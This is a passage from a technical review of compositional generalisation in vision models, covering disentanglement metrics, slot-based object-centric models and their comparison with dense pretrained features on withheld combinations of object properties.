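Schott and colleagues also examined what the models predicted when they were wrong. For this they used extrapolation, and compared how far the prediction and the true value lay from the training average:

r = |prediction − average| / |true value − average|

Suppose training includes sizes 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, and the test object has size 8. A model that predicts 5.3 has r = (5.3 − 3.5)/(8 − 3.5) = 0.4. Nearly all the models' r values were below 1, so the models tended to predict values within the training range. On three of the four datasets, the predictions of different models had correlations of at least 0.57 with each other but correlated negatively with the true values.

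The errors were mostly confined to the factor that had changed. When one factor took a new value and the others stayed within their training ranges, the models predicted the others nearly as well as on the random split, although with more variation. For an object of unfamiliar size, a model may predict the wrong size but usually still predicts the right position. The researchers call this modularity, and they found it in other methods as well as the disentanglement methods. They measured it only for interpolation and extrapolation, where one factor is clearly unfamiliar. In a withheld combination each value is familiar, so errors can't be attributed to a single unfamiliar factor.

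### Why a perfect code helps one network and not another

Across the four disentanglement methods, the DCI score correlated with R² (Pearson 0.63), though the strength of the correlation varied by dataset and split. Overall, these methods did no better than the supervised networks, and often did worse. The two results are consistent because the correlation only compares the disentanglement methods with one another.

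The correlation also doesn't show that a high DCI score on training images predicts success on new ones. Schott and colleagues calculated DCI on the codes of test images as well as training images, so an encoder that assigns the wrong codes to test images will tend to score worse on both measures.

They then replaced the encoder with an oracle that supplied the true factor values for every image. The small prediction network was trained on the training part of each split as before, and its R² was at least 0.99 on every split, even extrapolation. It only had to copy its input to its output, or flip the sign, which works equally well for any combination. The 2021 decoder also received the true factors, but it failed because it had to turn shape and position into pixels, and its training images did not determine how to do that for a square on the right.

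The oracle result also explains why the robot results looked more favourable. In the three robot tests where disentanglement clearly helped, the encoder had trained on every colour, so its output was still reliable, much like the oracle's. Schott and colleagues compare their set-up with the robot test in which the colours were also new to the encoder, and consider the two results consistent because disentanglement correlated somewhat with performance in both. A disentangled code seems to help a simple predictor as long as the encoder stays accurate, but training for disentanglement does little to keep the encoder accurate on combinations it has not seen.

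### Better measures of disentanglement

One reply to these findings is that the usual scores do not measure disentanglement properly. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) identifies two flaws. Common scores match each factor to the code dimension that carries the most information about it, so one dimension can be matched to both size and colour. Many scores also examine dimensions one at a time and can miss information spread over several. Suppose two dimensions are each 0 or 1, and the object is a cube when they differ and a ball when they match. Neither dimension alone gives any information about the shape, but the two together determine it.

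The researchers proposed two replacements, which both start by assigning each factor its own dimension. Single-neuron classification measures how accurately that dimension alone predicts the factor. If a is the accuracy and r the accuracy expected by chance, the score is (a − r)/(1 − r), or 0 if this is negative. With three equally common shapes, an accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.625. Neuron knockout removes the assigned dimension and measures how much less accurately a small network predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions. If the code is disentangled, the drop in accuracy should be large.

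By these measures, existing models were much less disentangled than their reputation suggests. On dSprites, a beta-VAE's assigned dimensions averaged a single-neuron score of 25%, while a small network using the whole code reached 89%.

Mahon and colleagues withheld combinations of shape and size, trained encoders on the remaining images and used a small network to predict both factors from the encoders' output. After correction for chance, no model's accuracy at predicting both factors on the withheld combinations exceeded 3% on dSprites or MPI3D. The best model reached 30% on Shapes3D. A fully supervised method scored zero on all three datasets, although its accuracy exceeded 95% on random test images.

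The new measures improved the prediction of success on withheld combinations. Across all three datasets, single-neuron classification had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on these combinations, compared with 0.49 for DCI. On Shapes3D alone, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72. The researchers say this contradicts the 2021 finding, based on the decoder's pixel errors, that disentanglement made no difference. But almost every model scored near zero on the other two datasets, so the evidence for a link within a single dataset comes from six kinds of model on Shapes3D.

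Faulty scores can't explain all the failures. The 2021 decoder received the true factors, and one of the 2022 encoders was trained on them directly, so neither experiment relied on a score to show that the code was disentangled.

### Vectors in place of single numbers

*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents each factor in the code with a vector, whereas most disentanglement methods use a single number. It adjusts the training objectives to make the vectors, rather than their individual entries, independent. The paper converts three methods to use vectors and, for comparison, converts a fourth, which already used vectors, to use single numbers. A linear model trained on 500 labelled codes then predicts the factors.

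| Method, on Shapes3D | DCI, numbers | DCI, vectors | R², numbers | R², vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

R² rose for all four methods, and also on MPI3D. The improvement did not come merely from longer codes. When the researchers lengthened an existing code by repeating each number, the scores stayed the same.

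To explain the improvement, Yang and colleagues point to the larger code's capacity, which lets it retain more information about each factor. Disentanglement does not seem to be the reason. Beta-TCVAE's DCI score fell by half while its R² nearly doubled, and a plain autoencoder, which is not trained to disentangle factors, also improved when its code grew.

Their test is also much easier than the one that removed squares, because they trained on a random 10% of the images and tested on the rest. Every Shapes3D image has 51 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one factor, so on average about five of them were in the training set. Each pairing of shape and object colour occurred in roughly 1,200 training images. Schott and colleagues would count such a split as in distribution. The vectors helped models learn from fewer images, but it is still unknown whether they would help with a pairing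 that never occurs in training.

### Drawing each factor in pixel space

Liang and colleagues traced their decoder's failure at withheld positions to its intermediate layers, where the separate x and y coordinates became increasingly mixed, and found two remedies.

The first approach changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y gets its own learned pattern, with the same dimensions as the image. Penalties favour simple patterns, and in practice the pattern for an x value became a vertical band and the pattern for a y value became a horizontal one. Later layers then only have to find where the bands cross. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on withheld ones.

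The second remedy adds images of single stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate without the other. Given a new pair of coordinates, a network trained only on stripes drew both stripes, forming a plus sign. When the training data also included a few dozen spots, all outside the withheld corner, the network drew proper spots inside the corner. Adding stripes also reduced the amount of training data needed. When the width of the image doubled, a network trained only on spots needed about eight times as many images to locate new spots reliably, while one trained on stripes and spots needed about twice as many.

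Both remedies map each factor into image space before the network combines the factors. The spatial broadcast decoder does something similar by giving every pixel its coordinates, which may partly explain why it could draw circles in the missing central patch.

It's hard to see how the stripes would carry over to other factors. A stripe shows an x coordinate without a y coordinate, but a square can't be drawn without a size and a position. Liang and colleagues do not claim that their methods apply universally. They tested them only on simple images of this kind and supplied the correct coordinates, so they did not test whether an encoder could infer the coordinates from an image.

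### Controlled difficulty and explicit binding

The easy and hard tests of 2021 differ both in how many images they remove and in how closely the remaining images resemble the missing ones, so either could have caused the failures. Camposampiero and colleagues separated the two in an evaluation published in November 2025. They kept the amount of training data the same, and accuracy still mostly fell as the number of shared values fell. A shortage of data is therefore not the whole explanation, and the result supports the suggestion that networks rely on similarity. Their models were supervised, so the evaluation did not test whether disentangled codes reduce this reliance. They also proposed Attribute Invariant Networks, a new architecture that was more accurate than standard ones and needed far fewer extra parameters than a fully separate network for each property.

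Another possibility, which Montero and colleagues raised in 2021, is that a disentangled code needs a further mechanism to bind its values together while keeping them independent. Tensor product representations, to which the title of *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) refers, are a classical way to do this. They multiply a vector for each value by a vector for its role and add the results:

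T = v_blue r_colourᵀ + v_cube r_shapeᵀ

If the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying T by r_colour gives exactly v_blue, because the shape term becomes zero. The calculation is the same whether the blue object is a cube or a ball, so a new pairing causes no difficulty at this step. But the encoder must already have produced v_blue and v_cube from its first image of a blue cube, and the encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* failed at that earlier step.

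## Slot models on synthetic scenes with altered objects

The autoencoders that failed on withheld combinations represented each whole image in a single code. A slot model represents each object in its own slot, so an unfamiliar object should affect only that slot. Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested this expectation and two others: that slots hold their objects' properties in a usable form, and that slot models also work when the whole scene changes.

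Researchers trained four kinds of slot model on five datasets with ten random seeds each, 200 models in all, and 50 VAEs for comparison. The images were all computer-generated and showed simple solids (CLEVR), overlapping coloured sprites (Multi-dSprites), rooms with a few objects (Objects Room), towers of blocks (Shapestacks) and Tetris pieces (Tetrominoes). Objects Room has no labels for object properties, so they used it only to test how well the models separated objects.

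The four slot models divide a scene in different ways. In Slot Attention, all slots compete at once for parts of the image. MONet fills its slots one at a time, using a recurrent network to choose each region from the part of the image not yet assigned to earlier slots. GENESIS also works in sequence, but it learns a probability distribution over ways to divide the scene, so it can generate new scenes. SPACE lays a grid over the image and tries to detect an object in each cell, with a few extra slots for the background.

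### Matching predictions to objects

Slots have no fixed order, so researchers have to match slots to objects before they can train or score a predictor. Dittadi and colleagues applied the same small predictor to every slot and then paired slots with objects in one of two ways. Loss matching compares each slot's predicted properties with each object's true properties. Mask matching compares the region each slot covers with the region each object covers. In both cases, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the best overall match.

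Suppose a scene contains a cube and a ball. Slot 1's prediction has an error of 0.2 for the cube and 0.9 for the ball, and slot 2's has errors of 0.1 and 0.7. Slot 2 fits the cube best, but pairing it with the cube would leave slot 1 with the ball, for a total error of 1.0. The algorithm therefore chooses the opposite pairing, which has a total error of 0.9.

This procedure does not work for a VAE, whose single vector has no separate part for each object. The predictor must output the properties of all objects at once, so it is larger and cannot reuse the same weights for each object. The researchers either matched its outputs to objects by loss or sorted the objects by their properties and required predictions in that order. Sorting adds a task for the predictor but also reveals part of the answer. For example, if three objects have random horizontal positions between 0 and 1 and the predictor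 must list them from left to right, it can always output 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and reach an R² of 0.5 without using the image.

Dittadi and colleagues therefore compared the VAEs with the best predictions possible without an image, which were often much better than random guesses. Dittadi still considers the comparison not entirely fair to the VAEs, because predicting a set of objects suits a representation that is already a set. Answering questions about a scene suits both kinds of representation better. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) uses this task to compare slots with dense features from pretrained encoders.

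### Property prediction in familiar scenes

On images like those in training, predictors could usually recover the objects' properties from the slots, and a linear predictor was often enough. On Tetrominoes, for example, a linear predictor using Slot Attention's slots perfectly identified which of the 19 shapes each object had. In other cases, such as shape on CLEVR, adding a hidden layer helped considerably. Predictions from the VAEs were generally worse and often close to a baseline that did not use the image. Larger predictors helped in a few cases but usually did not make the VAEs' predictions as accurate as those from the slots.

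Slots were more useful when the model had separated the objects well. The researchers measured separation with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on how often the model and the true segmentation agree on whether two object pixels belong together. The score is 1 for a perfect division and averages 0 for random ones. On every dataset, models with a higher ARI gave better property predictions. Models with a lower reconstruction error did too, but the relationship was weaker.

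### One altered object

The slot models trained only on the original images, then were tested on scenes that each had one altered object. The object had either a different colour or the texture of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. The test of a new shape added a triangle to Multi-dSprites scenes, which otherwise contain only ellipses, squares and hearts.

The paper presents its results only as plots, so the table below describes them in words. The table also includes the changes to whole scenes.

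| Change | Separation of objects | Properties of unaltered objects | Properties of altered objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | Little change, except for Slot Attention | Little change | Clearly worse |
| New texture | Worse in some cases | Little change | Clearly worse |
| New shape | Little change | Little change | Clearly worse |
| Grey square over part of the scene | Little change | No separate result | Worse for most properties |
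| Cropped and enlarged scene | Often much worse | No separate result | Worse for most properties |
| More objects | Somewhat worse | No separate result | Worse for most properties |

The results for unaltered objects support the main argument for slots. If one cube has a strange texture, a predictor can still recover the size and position of the ball next to it. But the study does not show that slots isolate such a change better than a flat code does. The VAEs showed a similar pattern, but their predictions were too poor to support a firm conclusion.

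The altered object's slot was much less reliable, even for properties that had not changed. The evaluation excluded the object's colour or material after a change of colour or texture, and it excluded the shape of the triangle, so the poor scores reflect errors in properties such as the size and position of a recoloured cube. Schott and colleagues found that an unfamiliar value of one factor mostly did not affect predictions of the others, but that did not hold within these slots.

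The cause could be the encoder or the predictor. To find out which, Dittadi and colleagues froze the slot models and retrained the predictors on the altered scenes. This improved predictions for the altered objects only slightly, so they concluded that the encoder was responsible. However, according to the paper's appendix, the retrained predictors learned only from the unaltered objects in those scenes. They never trained on an altered object's slot, so the experiment does not rule out that the slot contained the right information in an unfamiliar form.

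### Changes to the whole scene

To alter whole scenes, the researchers either covered 16% of the image with a grey square or cropped it to the middle two-thirds of its height and width and enlarged the crop to the original size. On CLEVR, they also trained models on scenes with at most six objects and tested them on scenes with up to ten.

The slot models still separated the objects fairly well when the grey square covered part of the scene and when the scene was crowded, but they often failed to do so after cropping. Dittadi suggests that this depends on how much each change affects individual objects. Adding objects leaves each object looking familiar, and the grey square resembles one strange new object. Cropping makes every object 50% larger, moves the objects further apart and pushes some partly out of view.

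Property predictions became worse for most properties on every dataset, despite good object separation. Retraining the predictors did not restore their accuracy. This retraining included the affected objects, so the evidence that the encoder caused the decline is better than in the tests with one altered object.

The VAEs handled extra objects better than the researchers expected. They were trained on scenes with at most six objects but typically reconstructed the right number in more crowded scenes, sometimes with the wrong size, colour or shape. A model therefore does not strictly need separate slots to reconstruct more objects than its training scenes contained, although the slot models' reconstruction error rose less.

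The 2022 study tested only changes that the encoder had not seen in training. Dittadi proposes a test in which the encoder trains on all of CLEVR and only the predictor's training set leaves something out, such as red objects. Disentanglement helped in this setting on the robot images, so the 2022 study omits the case where structured codes had worked best.

### Good separation with poor reconstruction

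*ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) reports results on a harsher test, in which every object can be unfamiliar. The training images show three to ten objects covered in realistic materials such as brick, fabric or forest floor. One test set replaces the 60 training materials with 25 new ones and the four training shapes with a cone, a ring, a 20-sided solid and a teapot. Another uses a single material for every object and the background, so that only light, shadow and perspective reveal the objects.

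The measure of separation is overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted region of 80 pixels and a true region of 100 pixels share 60 pixels, they cover 120 in total, so the overlap is 50%. Unlike the ARI in the 2022 study, this measure also penalises a model for mixing objects with the background. Each cell in the table gives the average overlap, followed by the reconstruction error.

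| Model | Familiar shapes and materials | New shapes and materials | One material throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 42.3%, 383 | 40.8%, 626 | 17.6%, 353 |
| IODINE | 29.2%, 340 | 26.3%, 504 | 17.5%, 315 |
| Slot Attention | 22.6%, 254 | 21.0%, 487 | 19.8%, 215 |
| MONet | 19.8%, 146 | 19.3%, 231 | 10.5%, 112 |

New shapes and materials barely reduced the overlap, but for most of these models it was already so low on familiar images that it could not fall much further. The reconstruction error changed much more, rising by 92% for Slot Attention. Dittadi and colleagues found the same pattern on simpler scenes. A new colour or texture often raised the reconstruction error sharply but affected the ARI only mildly, so a model can find an unfamiliar object without being able to represent it accurately.

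Among these four models, those that separated objects best also reconstructed the images worst. GNM, which encodes small patches that each contain an object, drew unfamiliar objects incorrectly, using shapes and materials learned in training, but put them mostly in the right places. MONet reproduced the images most accurately but tended to divide them into areas of similar colour, which often did not match the objects. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing details may help a model to separate objects.

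Reconstruction and object separation differed most clearly on the scenes made of one material. All four models reconstructed these scenes with lower error than the ordinary test images, probably because a single material is easier to reproduce, but they separated the objects less well.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing a slot model for detailed scenes. Dittadi describes a follow-up study with Samuele Papa and Ole Winther in which every object had a complex texture. Reconstruction error no longer predicted how useful the slots were, but the ARI still did. More recent models often start from the features of a large pretrained encoder. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that planning with such features still worked fairly well when appearances changed, with or without slots.

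### New combinations of properties in one object

The 2022 study tested new colours, textures and shapes, but not new pairings of familiar ones. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) compared Slot Attention with a plain Wasserstein autoencoder on the kind of split on which VAEs had failed. The splits withheld pill shapes in half of the colours on Shapes3D, and hearts in half of their rotations on dSprites.

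| Withheld combination | Slot model, training | Slot model, withheld | Plain autoencoder, training | Plain autoencoder, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: pills in half of the colours | 1.63 | 9.76 | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| dSprites: hearts in half of the rotations | 1.50 | 3.06 | 7.10 | 14.20 |

These are reconstruction errors. On Shapes3D, errors below about 20 are usually invisible in the reconstructed image. By that measure, the slot model succeeded and the plain autoencoder failed badly. The proofs for additive decoders do not cover this case. Montero and colleagues attribute the slot model's success to the way Slot Attention adds position information to every image patch and decodes each object separately.

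The result for hearts was weaker. The slot model seemed to recognise both the shape and the rotation but drew the heart imperfectly. This flaw is hard to detect from the average error because a badly drawn notch affects only a few pixels. The error only doubled, to 3.06, and the researchers' rule of thumb is that a dSprites error below about 10 should be invisible.

Most of the experiments used only one random seed. The researchers had trained several models in preliminary tests and found no significant differences between them. But slot models can vary widely from run to run. When Karazija and colleagues trained Slot Attention three times on CLEVR, its average overlap was 36.6%, with a standard deviation of 24.8 percentage points. The seed is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 9.76 and 180.34, but it could explain small differences between single runs.

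### Rotated hearts and Pentominoes

Montero and colleagues suspected that the hearts were difficult because of their local details. An upright heart has its notch at the top. If the training set has no upside-down hearts, it has no notches that open downwards, because squares and ellipses have no notches. For the withheld images, the model must then draw a new detail as well as a new combination.

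To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 960,000 images of Pentominoes, the twelve shapes that can be made by joining five equal squares edge to edge. Their outlines consist only of straight lines, outward corners and inward corners. The images vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The researchers withheld half of the rotations of four shapes (F, P, T and W, named after the letters they resemble). The other shapes still provided examples of lines and corners at the missing angles, so only the arrangement of these parts was new.

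The researchers also simplified Slot Attention to use one slot, because with several slots it tended to split a single Pentomino between them. For each pixel, the decoder then determines only whether the colour comes from the slot or the background.

The one-slot model drew the withheld combinations correctly, while the plain autoencoder made clear and systematic mistakes, so having twelve shapes instead of three was not enough for success. The errors roughly doubled for both models, from 1.11 to 2.15 for the one-slot model and from 5.30 to 10.55 for the plain autoencoder, as they had on the hearts. The conclusion that the slot approach failed on hearts and succeeded on Pentominoes therefore rests mainly on how the reconstructed images look.

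The results fit the explanation based on local details, but the paper gives no score for the one-slot model on hearts, so the change of model may also have contributed. This model has only one slot, so it cannot succeed by dividing a scene among several. Its success more likely comes from how it separates the object from the background and draws it.

The one-slot model could even draw shapes that were absent from training. Its error on the withheld shapes was 2.47 when one of the twelve shapes was withheld, 2.63 when three were, and 6.37 when six were. With six withheld, some corners were blurred, T shapes were deformed, and the model sometimes drew a V as a W.

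### Good reconstruction with poor classification

Montero and colleagues also trained predictors to name the shape and estimate its rotation from the same codes. They tested these predictors on new images of familiar combinations and on the withheld combinations.

| Measure | One-slot model, familiar | One-slot model, withheld | Plain autoencoder, familiar | Plain autoencoder, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
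| Shape accuracy | 97.7% | 49.9% | 49.0% | 25.8% |
| Rotation error | 0.022 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The one-slot model could draw an upside-down F, but a classifier using its code identified the withheld shapes only half the time, though this is still well above the 8% expected from guessing among twelve shapes. The rotation error rose about 19-fold and was almost as high as for the plain autoencoder.

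Two imaginary codes show how a model can draw a shape that a classifier cannot name. The first stores a shape's name and angle, such as "F, 200 degrees". A classifier can read the name directly at any angle, but the code cannot describe a shape other than the twelve it has names for. The second code lists the positions of the shape's five squares. It can describe any Pentomino at any angle, including shapes that never occurred in training. But turning an F upside down changes most of the list, so a classifier trained only on upright Fs may not give the new list the same name.

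The one-slot model behaved more as if it had the second kind of code, since it could draw unseen shapes but did not support reliable classification. In further tests, a linear classifier could not identify the shapes even on the training images. Nonlinear classifiers could, but did not generalise to the withheld combinations. Montero and colleagues conclude that the codes do not represent shape as an abstract property. They tested SLATE, another slot model, only on reconstructing Shapes3D and dSprites images, so it is unknown whether its codes have the same limitation.

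The code still described the outline of an upside-down F when the classifier failed to name it, since the decoder could not have drawn the letter accurately otherwise. A classifier trained on upside-down Fs as well could probably learn to name them. Good reconstruction of a new combination therefore shows that the encoder preserved the information and that its own decoder can use it, but not that another predictor can use the code without examples of that combination. For that, the code would have to represent an F in a similar way at every angle, which the reconstruction loss does not reward.

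## Object-centric and dense features from large pretrained encoders

Slot models trained from scratch can separate simple rendered objects but mostly fail on photographs. Current slot models therefore start from a large encoder pretrained on photographs, such as DINOv2, and usually keep it frozen. DINOv2 is a dense encoder, which means it outputs a grid of patch vectors without assigning them to objects. A predictor can also use this grid directly, so researchers can compare predictors with and without slots on the same features to test whether slots help with new combinations.

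### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of slot model as DINOSAUR in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. They suggest that pixel reconstruction fails on complex images because a model can quickly reduce its error by matching colours, which reveals objects only if each has a distinct colour. They tested ordinary Slot Attention on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of rendered scenes with scanned real objects on detailed backgrounds. It separated the objects about as well as cutting each image into regular blocks, and making the network larger did not solve the problem.

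DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learns from images without labels, and its features are similar across the patches of one object. A zebra's stripes alternate between black and white, for example, but the feature vectors of its patches should resemble one another. DINOSAUR uses these features as the target for reconstruction. The frozen encoder turns the image into patch vectors h, and Slot Attention groups them into K slots. The decoder works much as in ordinary Slot Attention, but for each slot and patch it predicts a feature vector ŷₖ instead of a colour. With mₖ for each slot's share of a patch, the reconstruction and the loss are:

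y = Σₖ mₖ ŷₖ and L = ‖y − h‖²

The model learns to predict a pretrained encoder's features instead of reconstructing the image. Features from four self-supervised training methods all worked reasonably well as targets. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) describes the same approach with DINOv2 features for three more recent slot models.

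In the main comparison below, DINOv2 produces 256 dense feature vectors of 384 numbers for each image, while its slot version, DINOSAURv2, produces seven slots of 256 numbers, about 55 times fewer numbers in total. Because the slot module computes the slots from the dense features, the slots cannot contain information about the image that the features lack. If slots give better results, they must either be easier for the predictor to use or benefit from what the slot module learned in its own training.

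Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, found evidence that slots are easier to use than dense features. They trained 684 transformers on 15 kinds of representation to answer questions about images, such as how many small green objects share the purple cube's material. A two-layer transformer answered better with DINOSAURv2 than with DINOv2 on three datasets, but with five layers DINOv2 almost caught up. The dense features contained the necessary information, but a small predictor could not extract it as well. The tests used the same kinds of scene as training, so they did not measure recombination.

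### Slots and dense features on withheld object types

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) extended this design to new combinations in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three visual worlds, where each complete combination of properties is one object type. CLEVRTex has 192 types, made from eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials. Super-CLEVR has 2,688 types of vehicle, which differ in shape, size, material, colour and texture. MOVi-C has 108 types of everyday object, which differ only in shape and size.

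In each world, the researchers withheld 20% of the types for testing. The easy training set contained the other 80%, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. In Super-CLEVR, models handled the withheld types as well as familiar ones at these levels, so the researchers reduced the shares to 10%, 5% and 1% (about 27 types). Every training set had 40,000 images with about 42 questions each, so the sets differed in diversity but not in size.

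The predictor, a transformer with two layers (small) or five layers (large), received the image representation and the question. The researchers also trained one predictor on the questions alone and another, the oracle, on the true properties of every object. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on scenes made of withheld types. The first and last columns are for the large predictor.

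| World and training set | Questions only | Dense, small | Slots, small | Dense, large | Slots, large | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 42.0 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 41.8 | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 41.4 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 45.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 44.9 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 91.6 |
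| Super-CLEVR, hard | 43.9 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 48.7 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 47.8 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 48.0 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 |

With the small predictor, accuracy with slots ranged from 0.3 points lower to 12.3 points higher than with dense features, and the large gains were all on CLEVRTex. With the large predictor, dense features were better by 0.8 to 3.5 points on all three easy sets, and the two were practically tied on the hard sets.

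Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalisation. This is true with the small predictor, but with the large one slots led by at most 0.4 points on the hard sets. Both representations also did badly there. On MOVi-C, for instance, they scored only six points above a predictor that never saw the image and almost 25 points below the oracle.

The results for SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images with text, were similar. Slots always helped the small predictor, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With the large predictor, dense features were better on all three Super-CLEVR sets, including the hard one, where they scored 54.3% and slots scored 53.5%.

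The number of slots also affects the comparison. The researchers used seven slots, one for each possible object and one for the background. When they used eleven on CLEVRTex, accuracy with the large predictor and the easy set rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, just above the dense features' 85.4%.

### Why the oracle also failed

The oracle's input was perfectly disentangled and divided into objects, and its accuracy on familiar types was at least 95.8% with the large predictor. But after training on the hard sets, it answered only 67% to 79% of questions about withheld types correctly. The oracle in the tests by Schott and colleagues generalised almost perfectly, but it only had to copy factor values to its output. Here the predictor also had to learn how words in a question relate to an object's properties, and it had few object types to learn from.

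The hard set in CLEVRTex has about 38 types, while there are 64 possible pairings of shape and material. If the types are a random selection, nearly four in five of the pairings that occur appear in only one size. A predictor could then learn to answer many questions about size from shape and material, even with a perfect representation, and this shortcut would fail on withheld types.

On the easy sets, the main difficulty was instead in the image representation. In MOVi-C, accuracy fell from 78.8% on familiar types to 60.0% on withheld ones for dense features and from 78.4% to 59.2% for slots, but only from 99.0% to 96.3% for the oracle. A withheld MOVi-C object can share only one of its two properties with any training object, and shape and size affect the same pixels. Both conditions made withheld combinations difficult for earlier models. Dividing the scene into objects gave no advantage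 here, probably because the new combination was within a single object.

### Computation and sample size

Training the predictor on DINOv2's dense features takes about four times as much computation per step as training it on slots, because the transformer has to process 256 image vectors instead of seven. On the easy Super-CLEVR set with the large predictor, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best accuracy, and finished 3.5 points ahead after three times as much. On the hard set, they were still not ahead after three times as much computation.

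These figures cover only the predictor, not the slot module's training, which took 300,000 steps for each version of each world. This training matters less if many predictors use the same slots.

Kapl and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 1,024 to 40,000. On the easy MOVi-C set, slots beat dense features at every training set size with the small predictor, while with the large predictor dense features caught up only at 40,000 images. Diversity mattered more than quantity for both slots and dense features. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set, which has half as many object types.

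### The slot module's training on the test worlds

Kapl and colleagues trained a new slot module on unlabelled images from each version of each world, but left the dense encoder, DINOv2, unchanged. The slot module could therefore learn which shapes, materials and backgrounds occur in that world and use its small code to represent them. Its training images did not include the withheld types, but some of the slots' advantage could still come from this adaptation rather than from the division into objects. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used the same design and acknowledge that differences in training data make direct comparisons harder.

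The same concern applies to the sample-size results. A predictor that uses slots may need fewer labelled images if the slot module has already trained on many unlabelled images of the same world.

Some controls in the 2026 study partly address this. In one, a cross-attention layer reduced DINOv2's 256 vectors to seven. These seven are weighted averages of the patches, but they do not compete for patches as slots do. The layer trained with the predictor, so it too could adapt to the test world. With the small predictor, it still did worse than slots in all nine comparisons. However, the layer learned from the answers to questions, while the slot module learned by reconstructing features.

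A closer control would train both modules by reconstruction on the same images. The researchers tried replacing Slot Attention with cross-attention in the reconstruction training. They report that it worked less well, but say it might have needed more tuning. This is some evidence that the slots themselves help, but not enough to settle the question.

Another option would be to train one slot module on ordinary photographs and use it unchanged in all three worlds. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) found in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* that slot models can transfer this way. They trained models on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on seven other datasets. The original DINOSAUR generally did best when trained on the same dataset it was tested on. But when they also fine-tuned the encoder, the COCO model did about as well on most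 datasets as models trained on those datasets, and better on MOVi-C. They measured only how well the models separated objects, so it is unknown whether slots trained on photographs would keep their advantage in answering questions about withheld types.

### Language models as evaluators

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) compared slots and dense features on photographs in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. They connected each vision model to a language model through a small network. They first trained this network on 558,000 images with text, then trained it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. Each resulting vision-language model can answer questions from many benchmarks without further training, whereas other researchers usually train a new predictor for each benchmark.

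The table shows accuracy with Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The blind model received random noise instead of image features. The last row is mFRESA, a simple baseline that the researchers added.

| Vision model | GQA, general questions | POPE, whether an object is present | OOD-CV, unusual textures and backgrounds | SugarCrepe, choosing the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
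| None (blind) | 40.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| DINOv2, 196 vectors | 61.8% | 83.3% | 58.4% | 88.1% |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 56.3% | 82.5% | 56.7% | 78.2% |
| mFRESA, 7 slots | 58.3% | 82.7% | 57.3% | 83.2% |

DINOv2 beat the slot models on all four of these benchmarks, though the slot models came close on two of them with only seven vectors. DINOv2's lead was largest on SugarCrepe, where the wrong caption may, for example, swap the attributes of two objects. SugarCrepe tests understanding of combinations, which is supposed to be a strength of slots. However, nobody removed the tested combinations from the training data, so it is not a withheld-combination test.

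With a smaller language model, Phi-2, the best slot model beat DINOv2 by 39.1% to 37.0% on one set of counterfactual questions, such as how many dogs there would be if two more arrived. With Qwen2-7B, DINOv2 was ahead again, by 45.7% to 42.3%. The blind model was the most accurate on counterfactual questions with a yes-or-no answer, so those questions are a poor test of the vision models.

Slots may have done better in the rendered worlds because the slot models had trained on them. These results are consistent with that explanation, since the researchers did not retrain the slot models for each benchmark here. But the results also fit the earlier finding that dense features benefit most from large predictors, since a language model is a far larger predictor than a five-layer transformer.

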